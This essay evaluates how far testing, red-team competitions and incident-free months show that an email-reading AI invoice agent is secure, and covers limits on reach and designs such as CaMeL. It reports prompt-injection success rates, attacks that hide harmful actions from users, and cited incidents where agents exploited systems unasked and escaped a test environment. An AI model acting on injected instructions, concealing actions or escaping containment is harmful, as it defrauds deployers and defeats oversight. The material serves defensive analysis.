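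Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* identifies two limits on what a fuzzer's estimate can cover. The fuzzer must be able to generate an input that triggers the flaw, and the checking software must be able to detect the effect. If an Android app has a vulnerability that appears only when the battery is low, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find it. A tool that checks for memory errors won't detect that an input has given an attacker administrator rights. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach, and that no general method can determine exactly which code that is.

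The invoice agent has the same two problems. Emails alone cannot trigger a flaw that appears only after the connector's maker rewrites a tool description. If staff check only the payments, they will not notice that the agent has copied supplier records into a reply. More trials of the same kind would not help. After 6,000 emails with no failure observed, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.05% on the failure rate, but the test would still have no chance of revealing either flaw.

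The Good-Turing estimate comes closest to covering unnamed risks, because a result can count as new before anyone has described it. If an unknown kind of attack made the invoice agent call its tools in an unusual order, the company's records would contain a new combination. But if the attack made the agent pay a false invoice through its usual steps, the result would count as new only if the clerk recognised the invoice as false.

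The company can extend its tests by varying the connector's replies and the agent's memory as well as the emails, and by recording every tool call. But each new source of trials needs its own estimate. In 2018, Böhme listed combining estimates from different fuzzers into one figure as a problem for future research.

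## What attack trials and months without an incident show

The estimates in the previous section don't cover deliberate attackers. For that risk, deployers tend to cite either trials in which people attacked the agent, or its model, and mostly failed, or months of operation without an incident. An attack that fails 99.5% of the time can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying, and six months without an incident are compatible with an average of one every two months.

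### Known attacks and new ones

The result of a trial depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates office work, travel, team chat and banking. The strongest of the benchmark's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

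The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a company's set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and neither percentage applies to a current model, but the gap between old and new attacks is not unique to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of those defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

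### Two public competitions

Competitions collect attacks from far more people than a company could hire. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large ones with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The first lasted a month in spring 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes the results of the second.

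| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Route of attack | The chat, or data the agent reads | Data the agent reads |

In the first competition, every model broke every rule that participants targeted. Attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and attacks through outside data in 27.1%. The success rate was 36.8% for forbidden actions triggered by outside data, the category closest to a false payment by the invoice agent.

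These percentages are higher than the 3.4% in the table because they count sessions instead of attempts. Zou and colleagues also replayed 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, at least one succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. A vendor could therefore cite a success rate of 3% or 60% from the same competition. Before comparing two such rates, a deployer needs to know what counted as an attempt in each and whether the attacks were chosen because they had worked before.

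The second competition is closer to the invoice agent's situation, because participants could only place text in something the agent would read, such as an email. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models had some of the lowest rates. However, participants did not know which model they were attacking, so there was little room for bias. Vendors have since released newer models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

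Dziemian and colleagues gave participants advantages that a real attacker would rarely have. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action to cause, and saw the agent's response at once. The organisers also had vendors switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks that get only one turn.

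However, the rates are not an upper bound for every attacker, because they average over beginners and experts and exclude successful attacks that the user could have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Since nobody has to approve the invoice agent's payments and staff reconcile the accounts only every third day, someone who wants a false payment may not care what the agent writes afterwards, which would make 16% the relevant rate for that attacker.

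### Which attacks carry over to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had beaten one model against the others. The 44 attacks in their sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights it, but CAISI helped analyse the data, so this is not independent confirmation.

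A company that chooses a weaker model to save money therefore faces both the people who develop attacks on that model and anyone who has a message that worked against a stronger model. Such a message may well work the first time.

Dziemian and colleagues have published 95 of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen, choosing ones that did not work on any of the closed models in the competition. They share the rest only with developers and government institutes or on request. This is a responsible way to publish, but if a deployer tries those 95 on an agent that uses one of the closed models, the attacks will almost certainly all fail, and because of how they were chosen, this is no evidence that the agent is secure.

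### From one attempt to a campaign

An attacker can keep trying. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 3.2% (all models in the second competition) | 28% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
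| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing. Spread over 50 working days, that is ten a day in a mailbox that receives 400. To keep such a campaign's chance of success below 5%, the company would need a model that fails about once in 10,000 attempts, 50 times better than the best result in the competition. By the rule of three, showing that a model is that good would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

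The formula assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Suppose the company detects each failed attempt with probability q and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens is

p / (p + q(1 − p))

however many attempts they had planned. With a success rate of 0.5% and a 5% chance of detecting each failure, this comes to 9%, compared with 92% for 500 undisturbed attempts. Even weak detection is therefore valuable if it leads to action. The difficulty is in the shutting out, because anyone can write to the invoice agent from a new address. If the company only deletes each message it detects, the attacker can carry on and the first formula applies again.

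### Why attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which did not hold in a 2025 CAISI study. CAISI's attacks on five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and repeating each attack 25 times raised the average only to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion. Some attacks probably work nearly every time in a given situation and others almost never do, so repeating a failed attack rarely helps.

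The second competition shows the same thing on a larger scale. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, Opus 4.5 should have resisted every attempt in about 7 scenarios, but it did so in 24. Participants spread their attempts unevenly, which explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably also much harder to attack than others. When the chance of success varies like this, the campaign formula overestimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once. In an extreme case, a rate of 0.5% could mean that one attacker in twenty succeeds on 10% of attempts and the rest never succeed. A randomly chosen attacker would then have a 5% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, whereas the formula gives 39%.

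Other effects make the formula's answer too low. An attacker can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the invoice agent and make the first thousand attempts there, where the company cannot see them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If each rehearsed email had a 50% chance of working, two would give the attacker about a 75% chance. The real agent would differ from the copy, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be far above the 1% that the formula gives for two attempts with a 0.5% chance each.

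Participants also vary in skill. In the second competition, one participant wrote a set of nearly identical messages that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An average over 464 people poorly predicts what that person would achieve. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants as a group did not improve much over time. However, attacks on several models had sudden runs of success, which may have followed the discovery of a good method.

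The size of these errors is unknown, so the company should not quote 39% or 92% as the probability that someone will defraud it. The calculation is still useful for rejecting the claim that a 0.5% rate is low enough to ignore.

### Six months without a failure

Suppose the invoice agent has run for six months and the company knows of no incident. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much a record like this is worth. They were writing about systems such as aircraft controls, for which the requirement can be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, and that the observer starts with no information about that rate. After a time t₀ without a failure, the chance of a further time t without one is then

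t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After six months without an incident, the company therefore has an 86% chance of one more month without one, a 50% chance of another six months and a 33% chance of another year. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure has to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure first.

Littlewood and Strigini expected people to dispute the starting assumption of no information. Their general formula allows for earlier knowledge, which in the simplest case counts as extra months without an incident. If the company could add a year's clean record from a similar agent elsewhere, the chance of another six months without an incident would rise from 50% to 75%. But they warned that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The record of an agent with the same model but a different connector might count almost in full or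 hardly at all.

It is harder to assume a constant rate for an agent. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a system, so only a long run without failures after the repair can restore confidence. The same applies to any update, so the company cannot count all six months as evidence without checking what the connector's weekly updates changed.

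They also assumed that the system would go on working in a similar environment. That is reasonable for an aircraft, which meets roughly the same weather every year, but the invoice agent's environment changes overnight when a fraudster discovers it. Six months without a successful attack could mean that the agent resisted 500 attempts or that nobody made any, in which case the company has learned nothing about the agent's resistance. The company can tell which happened only if it keeps the agent's incoming mail and looks for failed attempts.

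### The honeymoon of new software

A new product may also have a quiet start because attackers have not yet learned how it works. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers, in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*. In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first reported vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second, although one would expect researchers to find the easiest flaws first and then slow down. Clark and colleagues call the period before the first report the honeymoon. Its median length was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54.

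The effect is moderate. Even if vulnerabilities arrived at a constant rate, the first interval would be the longer one in about half of releases. Some releases also shipped with a flaw already published for an earlier version, and counting these reduced the median honeymoon to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0.

Of the first vulnerabilities found in each release, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they were evidently not easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers' familiarity with a program matters more than its quality soon after a release.

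If the company's agent has been in use for three months and nobody has reported a vulnerability, its record matches that of the typical program in the study, and all of those programs turned out to be vulnerable. The comparison favors the agent, because thousands of people examined those programs and perhaps nobody outside the company has examined the agent. Attackers also already know the model inside it and probably the MCP standard, so the agent may be largely familiar to them even though it is new to its owner. If so, its honeymoon could be short.

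### How long flaws stay hidden

Even when someone has found a flaw, the public may not hear of it for years. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker does not know about) from 2002 to 2016. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reports that 40% of them were still unknown to the public. On average, 6.9 years passed between private discovery and publication. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed private for more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). The median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days, so an attacker who knew of a flaw could often use it long before it became public.

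Eighteen months without a public report is weak evidence that a product has no flaw. If three-quarters of flaws stay out of public view for that long, then by Bayes' rule, 18 months without a report would lower a 10% probability of a flaw only to 7.7%. RAND also measured the time from when someone found the flaw. A flaw that nobody has found yet will probably take longer to become public, so the absence of reports is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

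However, RAND's numbers come from one private collection, and *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) cautions that they apply only to similar collections. A practitioner quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average shelf life closer to one year. If flaws became public at a constant rate, after one year on average, 18 months without an incident would lower the 10% to 2.4%, a much more reassuring result.

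Motherboard also reports RAND's finding that outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws after a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study measured how often flaws became public. A spy agency or criminal group that rediscovers a flaw has no reason to announce it, so the low figure doesn't show that a hidden flaw is fairly safe from other attackers.

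### Faster searching with AI

People did nearly all the searching in both of these studies, but in 2026 it is no longer safe to assume that they will. In the gym and Hugging Face incidents, agents exploited systems that nobody had asked them to attack. If attackers' unfamiliarity with a new product protects it, an agent that can examine unfamiliar software within minutes removes much of that protection.

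A small change to Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows what this does to an existing record. Suppose that from now on incidents become k times as frequent as they were during the clean period. The chance of a further time t without one is then

t₀ / (t₀ + kt)

After six months without an incident, the chance that the next six will also pass without one falls from 50% to 25% if incidents become three times as frequent (k = 3), and to 9% if they become ten times as frequent (k = 10). Two incidents are far too few to estimate k, which will differ between systems. It could be below 1 for a widely used connector if its maker finds flaws with the same tools as attackers and repairs them first. The invoice agent as a whole is unlikely to benefit like this unless the company searches for flaws itself, because no one else has that combination of parts to test.

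### Incidents that nobody has noticed

All of these calculations assume that incidents are discovered immediately. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026, but the government did not learn of this incident until September. Officials who checked the portal's record in July or August would have found nothing wrong. With a three-month delay, a six-month record contains only three months of usable evidence, and the chance of another six months without an incident falls from 50% to 33%.

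Some incidents never come to light. If the company notices a share d of them, its clean months count for only that share, and the formula becomes

dt₀ / (dt₀ + t)

With d at 50%, six quiet months again give a 33% chance of six more without an incident; with d at 10%, the chance falls to 9%. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisits the pair's original paper and reports a similar problem in testing. Faster computers had made very long test runs practical, so the main doubt had shifted from the length of the run to whether the checks would recognise a failure when it happened.

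This doubt is serious for agents because most of the 8,648 successful attacks in the second competition left no trace in the agent's reply to its user. Dziemian and colleagues note that many agents log their tool calls, but that these logs are usually too long and complicated for people to check.

The company can estimate d for false payments by planting harmless ones in the accounts without warning the finance staff. If it plants 20 and the staff catch 8, d is about 40%, and six quiet months support a 29% chance of six more. This estimate is rough because 20 is a small sample, and it requires the staff to treat the planted payments like any others, but it is better than assuming that they catch everything. It would not apply to data theft, because unless someone checks what the agent sends out, d for data theft is close to zero and the quiet months are almost no evidence.

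## Limiting the damage without knowing the attack

The company with the invoice agent cannot list every possible attack, and neither trials nor months without incident give it a defensible probability that one will succeed. It can still work out how much a successful attack could cost, because that depends mostly on what the agent can do and how soon someone stops it.

### Reach

An agent's reach is everything it could read, change or send if an attacker controlled it completely. To find the invoice agent's reach, the company assumes that the model will do whatever an attacker wants, then works out what the agent still couldn't do. This assumption is much too pessimistic for most models most of the time, but the company no longer has to predict the attack, because a malicious email, a poisoned note in memory and a backdoor in the model would all give the attacker the same permissions.

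| | What the invoice agent can reach | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The mailbox, 12,000 supplier records, orders, its own memory | None |
| Change | Payments, its own memory | 2,000 euros per payment and 50 payments a day |
| Send | Replies to suppliers, referrals to staff, the reference text on a payment | None |

Four premises turn this list into a maximum loss:

1. The list is complete, and includes what other systems and people do because of the agent's output.
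2. Something other than the model enforces each limit, and the limit holds against an attacker.
3. Someone notices the harm within a known time and can stop the agent.
4. The company can state the most it could lose each day.

If all four hold, then whatever the attack was,

worst loss = largest loss per day × days until someone stops the agent

### The largest possible payment fraud

Staff reconcile the accounts every third day, so an attacker who starts just after a reconciliation has three days:

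2,000 euros × 50 payments × 3 days = 300,000 euros

If the payment system also caps total payments at 10,000 euros a day, the worst loss falls to 30,000 euros. Daily reconciliation without the cap would reduce it to 100,000 euros, and both together would reduce it to 10,000 euros.

The three days are the least certain part of the calculation. Suppose staff catch 40% of false payments, as in the earlier example with planted payments. They would almost certainly notice a theft that used all 150 available payments. An attacker who made only one false payment between reconciliations to avoid notice would make 2.5 on average by the time staff caught one, for a total of only 5,000 euros.

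That result assumes staff are equally likely to catch any false payment. If they never recognise a certain kind, such as a small invoice for a plausible service, the theft could continue indefinitely. At 10,000 euros a day, the loss would reach 2.5 million euros in a year of 250 working days. The company therefore needs at least one check that does not rely on an invoice looking wrong, such as asking a sample of suppliers to confirm what they received.

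### Why stolen records are different

The payment cap does not protect the 12,000 supplier records. An attacker might copy them all within minutes, and reconciliation would not reveal the theft because no money would be missing. Even immediate detection might come too late, because nobody can undo the copying in the way a bank can sometimes recover a payment.

The company has to reduce what the agent can read or what it can send. Each invoice concerns one supplier, so the record system could return one record per email, up to 400 a day. An attacker would then need 30 days to read all 12,000, but this limit helps only if someone compares the records read with the day's senders. The record system could also withhold fields the agent doesn't need, such as the bank account if the payment system looks it up from a supplier number.

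Closing the outward routes is harder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that where the rules permit email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send data out in a plausible message. The company could restrict the agent to fixed replies ("invoice received", "order number missing") sent only to the address on file. The reference text on payments would need the same restriction, because an attacker could hide data there too.

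### Working back from losses to unsafe actions

A list of permissions shows what an agent can do, but not which combinations of actions and circumstances cause harm. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this, along with its security extension, STPA-Sec, because it covers interactions that checks of single components miss. STPA-Sec starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works back to their causes. One pass through the invoice agent might go as follows:

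1. State the loss. The company pays money that it does not owe.
2. Describe the dangerous state that leads to it. A payment is on its way to the bank, but no order justifies it.
3. Draw who controls what. Staff set the agent's limits, the agent instructs the payment system, and the payment system instructs the bank. Staff learn the results from bank statements every third day.
4. Ask how each instruction could lead to the dangerous state.
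5. Look for causes, and set a rule that prevents the state whatever the cause.

For the fourth step, the method offers four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe:

| Kind of unsafe action | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Not giving an instruction | The agent does not refer a suspicious invoice to staff |
| Giving a harmful one | It pays an invoice that matches no order |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pays first and checks the order afterwards |
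| Continuing too long or stopping too soon | It goes on paying a supplier after staff have reported a problem |

The agent might pay an invoice that has no order behind it because of a malicious email, a connector that returns a false order, or a misread number. The same rule guards against all three. Before releasing money, the payment system checks the purchasing system directly for an open order with that supplier for at least the amount being paid, and it pays only into the account on file. An attacker could still trigger an early payment to a genuine supplier, but to collect the money they would have to be that supplier or change the records, which the agent can only read.

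The rule also prevents honest mistakes, which an analysis of attacks alone might miss. But like the company's table of risks, it misses any part of the system that nobody included. The agencies recommend STPA-Sec but give no worked example or evidence that it finds more problems in agents than other methods do.

### Rules that do not depend on recognising an attack

Some design rules limit what a prompt injection can achieve even if nothing detects it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily make an agent with all three steal data. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He also points out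 that an agent can send data out in almost limitless ways, including by loading an image from a web address.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
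- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The invoice agent has all three. The company could remove the first by accepting email only from known suppliers, but an attacker may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. It could remove the second by cutting off access to the supplier records and the payment system, but the agent would then have little to do. It could also keep all three and have a person approve every payment, up to 50 a day, but Meta acknowledges that people may approve such requests blindly.

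Another option is to separate the part of the system that decides what to do from the part that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this with two models, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. A privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program that sets out every step. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and returns values such as a name or an amount. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the deployer's policies and allows or refuses the call.

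For the invoice agent, the privileged model would write the program before anyone opened an email: read the supplier number, order number and amount; find the order; pay if everything matches; otherwise refer the invoice to staff. An email that asked for all 12,000 records could not add that request to the program and could change only the three values. Parameterised queries protect databases in a similar way.

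The three values still matter, because a false amount is enough for fraud. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested a related design of their own on simulated banking tasks, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. According to Garby and colleagues, tracking the flow of data cannot solve such cases, and CaMeL's developers had excluded the same case from the threats their design covers.

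The invoice agent's whole job is to make the payments specified in documents. Separation can stop a malicious invoice from making the agent do something else, but the company still needs the order check and the daily cap to deal with a false invoice.

Separation also doesn't work for every task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the privileged model cannot plan a task whose steps are given in untrusted data, such as "do whatever this email asks".

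### What these designs cost in usefulness

Agents under such restrictions complete fewer tasks, and several studies from 2026 measured the drop. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks that one agent delegates to others, and measured attacks on a different benchmark. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks. *SPA* (2026) tested a similar design, which also plans before it reads. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences against attacks that a second model kept rewriting to make them work better. The table shows their results for attacks on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

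| Safeguard | Effect on tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Down 21.6 points on average | From 12.9% to 0.2% |
| Adding CaMeL's policy checks (Garby and colleagues) | From 67–71% to 37.5% | From 0.8% to 0% |
| Adding data-flow rules (*SPA*) | From 53% to 29% | From 0.4% to 0% |
| DRIFT, which limits tool calls to a plan (Ma and colleagues) | Down 18 points | From 52.4% to 6.4% |
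| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy (Ma and colleagues) | Down by up to 7 points | From 52.4% to 7.7% |
| PIGuard, which filters suspicious text (Ma and colleagues) | Down by a quarter to a half | From 52.4% to 28.0% |

PIGuard had blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, so a company that tested it only on those would have thought it perfect. Limits on actions held up better when the attacks adapted. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, though it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. They included one of their own defences in the comparison, so they had an interest in the result.

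Most of the protection in CaMeL and *SPA* seems to come from fixing the plan in advance. Once the plan was fixed, adding rules about the flow of data stopped less than one more attack in every hundred and reduced task completion by 24 to 33 percentage points. These results probably understate the rules' value, because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and an attacker who knew about the plan would concentrate on the data. The banking results also rest on only 16 tasks, and Garby and colleagues give the 37.5% figure a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way.

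CaMeL reduces task completion more for some models than for others. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, it reduced completed tasks by 13.4 points instead of 21.6. The reduction may be smaller for later versions of these models, although the trend was not perfectly regular.

The loss of usefulness also depends on the tasks, as two studies of tool filtering show. In this simple safeguard, a model chooses which tools a task needs before the agent starts, and the agent gets no others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) cites published results for a 2024 model, in which filtering cut successful attacks to 6.5% and left the number of completed tasks about the same. *NOMOS* (2026), which tested filtering on a single set of tasks, found that it let 11.8% of attacks through.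 Filtering also reduced usefulness by more than twice as much as the paper's own checks on tool calls, which reduced it by 8.3 points. A company therefore has to measure the loss on its own work. The invoice agent does the same job every day, so staff could choose its tools once, by hand, and probably lose nothing.

### When the limits do not hold

Reach analysis relies on claims about limits instead of a guess about attackers, but those claims can also be wrong, as the gym's booking software showed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. ASD's ACSC warns that a system which checks permissions only at start-up may keep applying an outdated decision. The company should try to break each limit directly, using the agent's credentials but not its model. It could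 try to pay 2,001 euros, make a 51st payment, and request a second supplier's record.

Connecting an agent to other agents can extend its reach even if nobody changes its permissions. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database caused the third agent to also email the applicants' data to an outsider. The first two agents had treated the database's contents as untrusted, but the third received them as part of its instructions. Passing data and instructions between agents separately stopped this but reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average. Such attacks were rare on the benchmark, at 0.2% of attempts, but a company that had assessed each agent alone would have missed them.

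If a finance assistant acts on the invoice agent's notes, the invoice agent's reach therefore includes the assistant's permissions. Staff can extend its reach too. Invoices above 2,000 euros go to a member of staff, who may approve a false one for 40,000 euros because the agent has attached a convincing explanation. The 300,000-euro figure leaves out such approvals, and the company should add whatever staff can approve based on what the agent tells them.

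Software meant to contain an agent may itself have flaws that an attacker can exploit. Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL's interpreter, including one that let untrusted values become trusted and two that let secret information leak. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment partly through a previously unknown vulnerability in third-party software, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the incident does not show how often an ordinary deployed agent would escape.

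A second limit, in a system that does not share the first one's flaws, reduces this danger. The company could have the agent pay from a separate bank account that holds 30,000 euros and has no overdraft. Only staff could top it up, after each reconciliation. If an attacker got past the payment system's daily cap, the bank would still refuse to pay out more than the balance.

Some losses have no such maximum. If a supplier suffers fraud because of the stolen records, the company may face claims that it cannot estimate in advance. It should record such losses as uncapped, because a guess would make the total look more certain than it is.

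### Whether tight limits remove the benefit

ASD's ACSC and its partners favour tight limits on AI agents in their May 2026 guidance. They say that the tools for securing agents have gaps and that standards are immature. They write that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, which can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until tools, standards and evaluations improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

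The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to extend their autonomy in stages. They say the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

One of their scenarios closely resembles the invoice agent. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. Detection is slow because the logs show a trusted agent doing its work, so a company in that position could not count on three days.

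Taken literally, the advice seems to rule out the invoice agent in its present form, since the agent spends money and reads confidential records. Critics could object that an agent confined to harmless tasks is hardly worth having, and the measurements partly support them. A design that reduces completed tasks from about 70% to 37.5% could easily take more staff time than it saves. Meta also concedes that its rule does not fit some of the most wanted uses, such as background work in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

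But those figures come from general-purpose agents facing varied tasks, and an agent with a narrow job can often work within narrow limits. Reading one supplier record at a time doesn't hinder the invoice agent, because it never needed the other 11,999. The order check causes little disruption if most invoices have an order. The daily cap does create extra work for staff. Suppose the agent normally makes 40 payments a day averaging 400 euros, or 16,000 euros in total. A cap of 10,000 euros would send about 15 of them to staff, which at five minutes each is an hour and a quarter of work a day. The agent would still handle the other 25, and the most that payment fraud could take within its limits would fall from 300,000 euros to 30,000.

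The objection is much stronger for an agent that is useful because it can act freely. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let that content determine the action, as in "do everything on the list at this address". The rate was much lower when the user named the action, even if details such as the amount came from a document. An assistant that carries out whatever arrives by email is therefore both the hardest kind of agent to limit and one of the easiest to attack. The company may find no limits that keep the worst loss tolerable and the product useful.

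## Deciding when no probability can be defended

Limits reduce what an attack through the invoice agent can cost, but the company still has to decide whether to run the agent at all. It could keep the agent in full use with its current permissions. It could restrict the agent by adding the order check, the daily cap of 10,000 euros and access to one supplier record at a time. Or it could wait six months, processing invoices by hand, and hope that better tests appear. The usual way to choose is to weight each possible result by its probability, but the company cannot defend a figure for the probability that matters most.

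### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways to arrive at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by counting how often similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to extend a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases, and has to rely on judgement. Economists usually call the first two situations risk and the last one uncertainty.

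Risk in this sense is easy to plan for. In one of Knight's examples, a champagne producer knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages. The invoice agent's ordinary mistakes are similar. The agent reads 400 emails a day, so the company can count how often it misreads an amount and budget for the errors.

Many situations fall between those with known odds and those with no basis for estimating odds. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. When Ellsberg informally asked people how they would bet, most preferred the first urn for a bet on red and also for a bet on black. No set of probabilities fits both preferences, because red and black would both have to be more likely in the first urn.

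Ellsberg attributed the preference to ambiguity, which depends on how much information someone has about the likelihoods, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. One of his examples is the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and the fraudster who writes to the company's agent is such an opponent. The company has a competition result for the model, a clean scan of unknown sensitivity and six months without a known incident, and these suggest very different chances of a successful attack.

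*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on them. The book is about policy over many decades, but its definition also fits parts of a six-month decision about invoices.

| Part of the invoice decision | Kind | Reason |
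|---|---|---|
| How often the agent misreads an ordinary invoice | Risk | The company can count errors in a large sample |
| Whether a known kind of attack will cause a false payment | Ambiguity | There is evidence, but it is thin and inconsistent |
| Whether an undescribed attack could get past the limits | Deep uncertainty | Nobody has a model of the attack |
| How bad the theft of 12,000 supplier records would be | Deep uncertainty | Finance and legal staff may value it differently |

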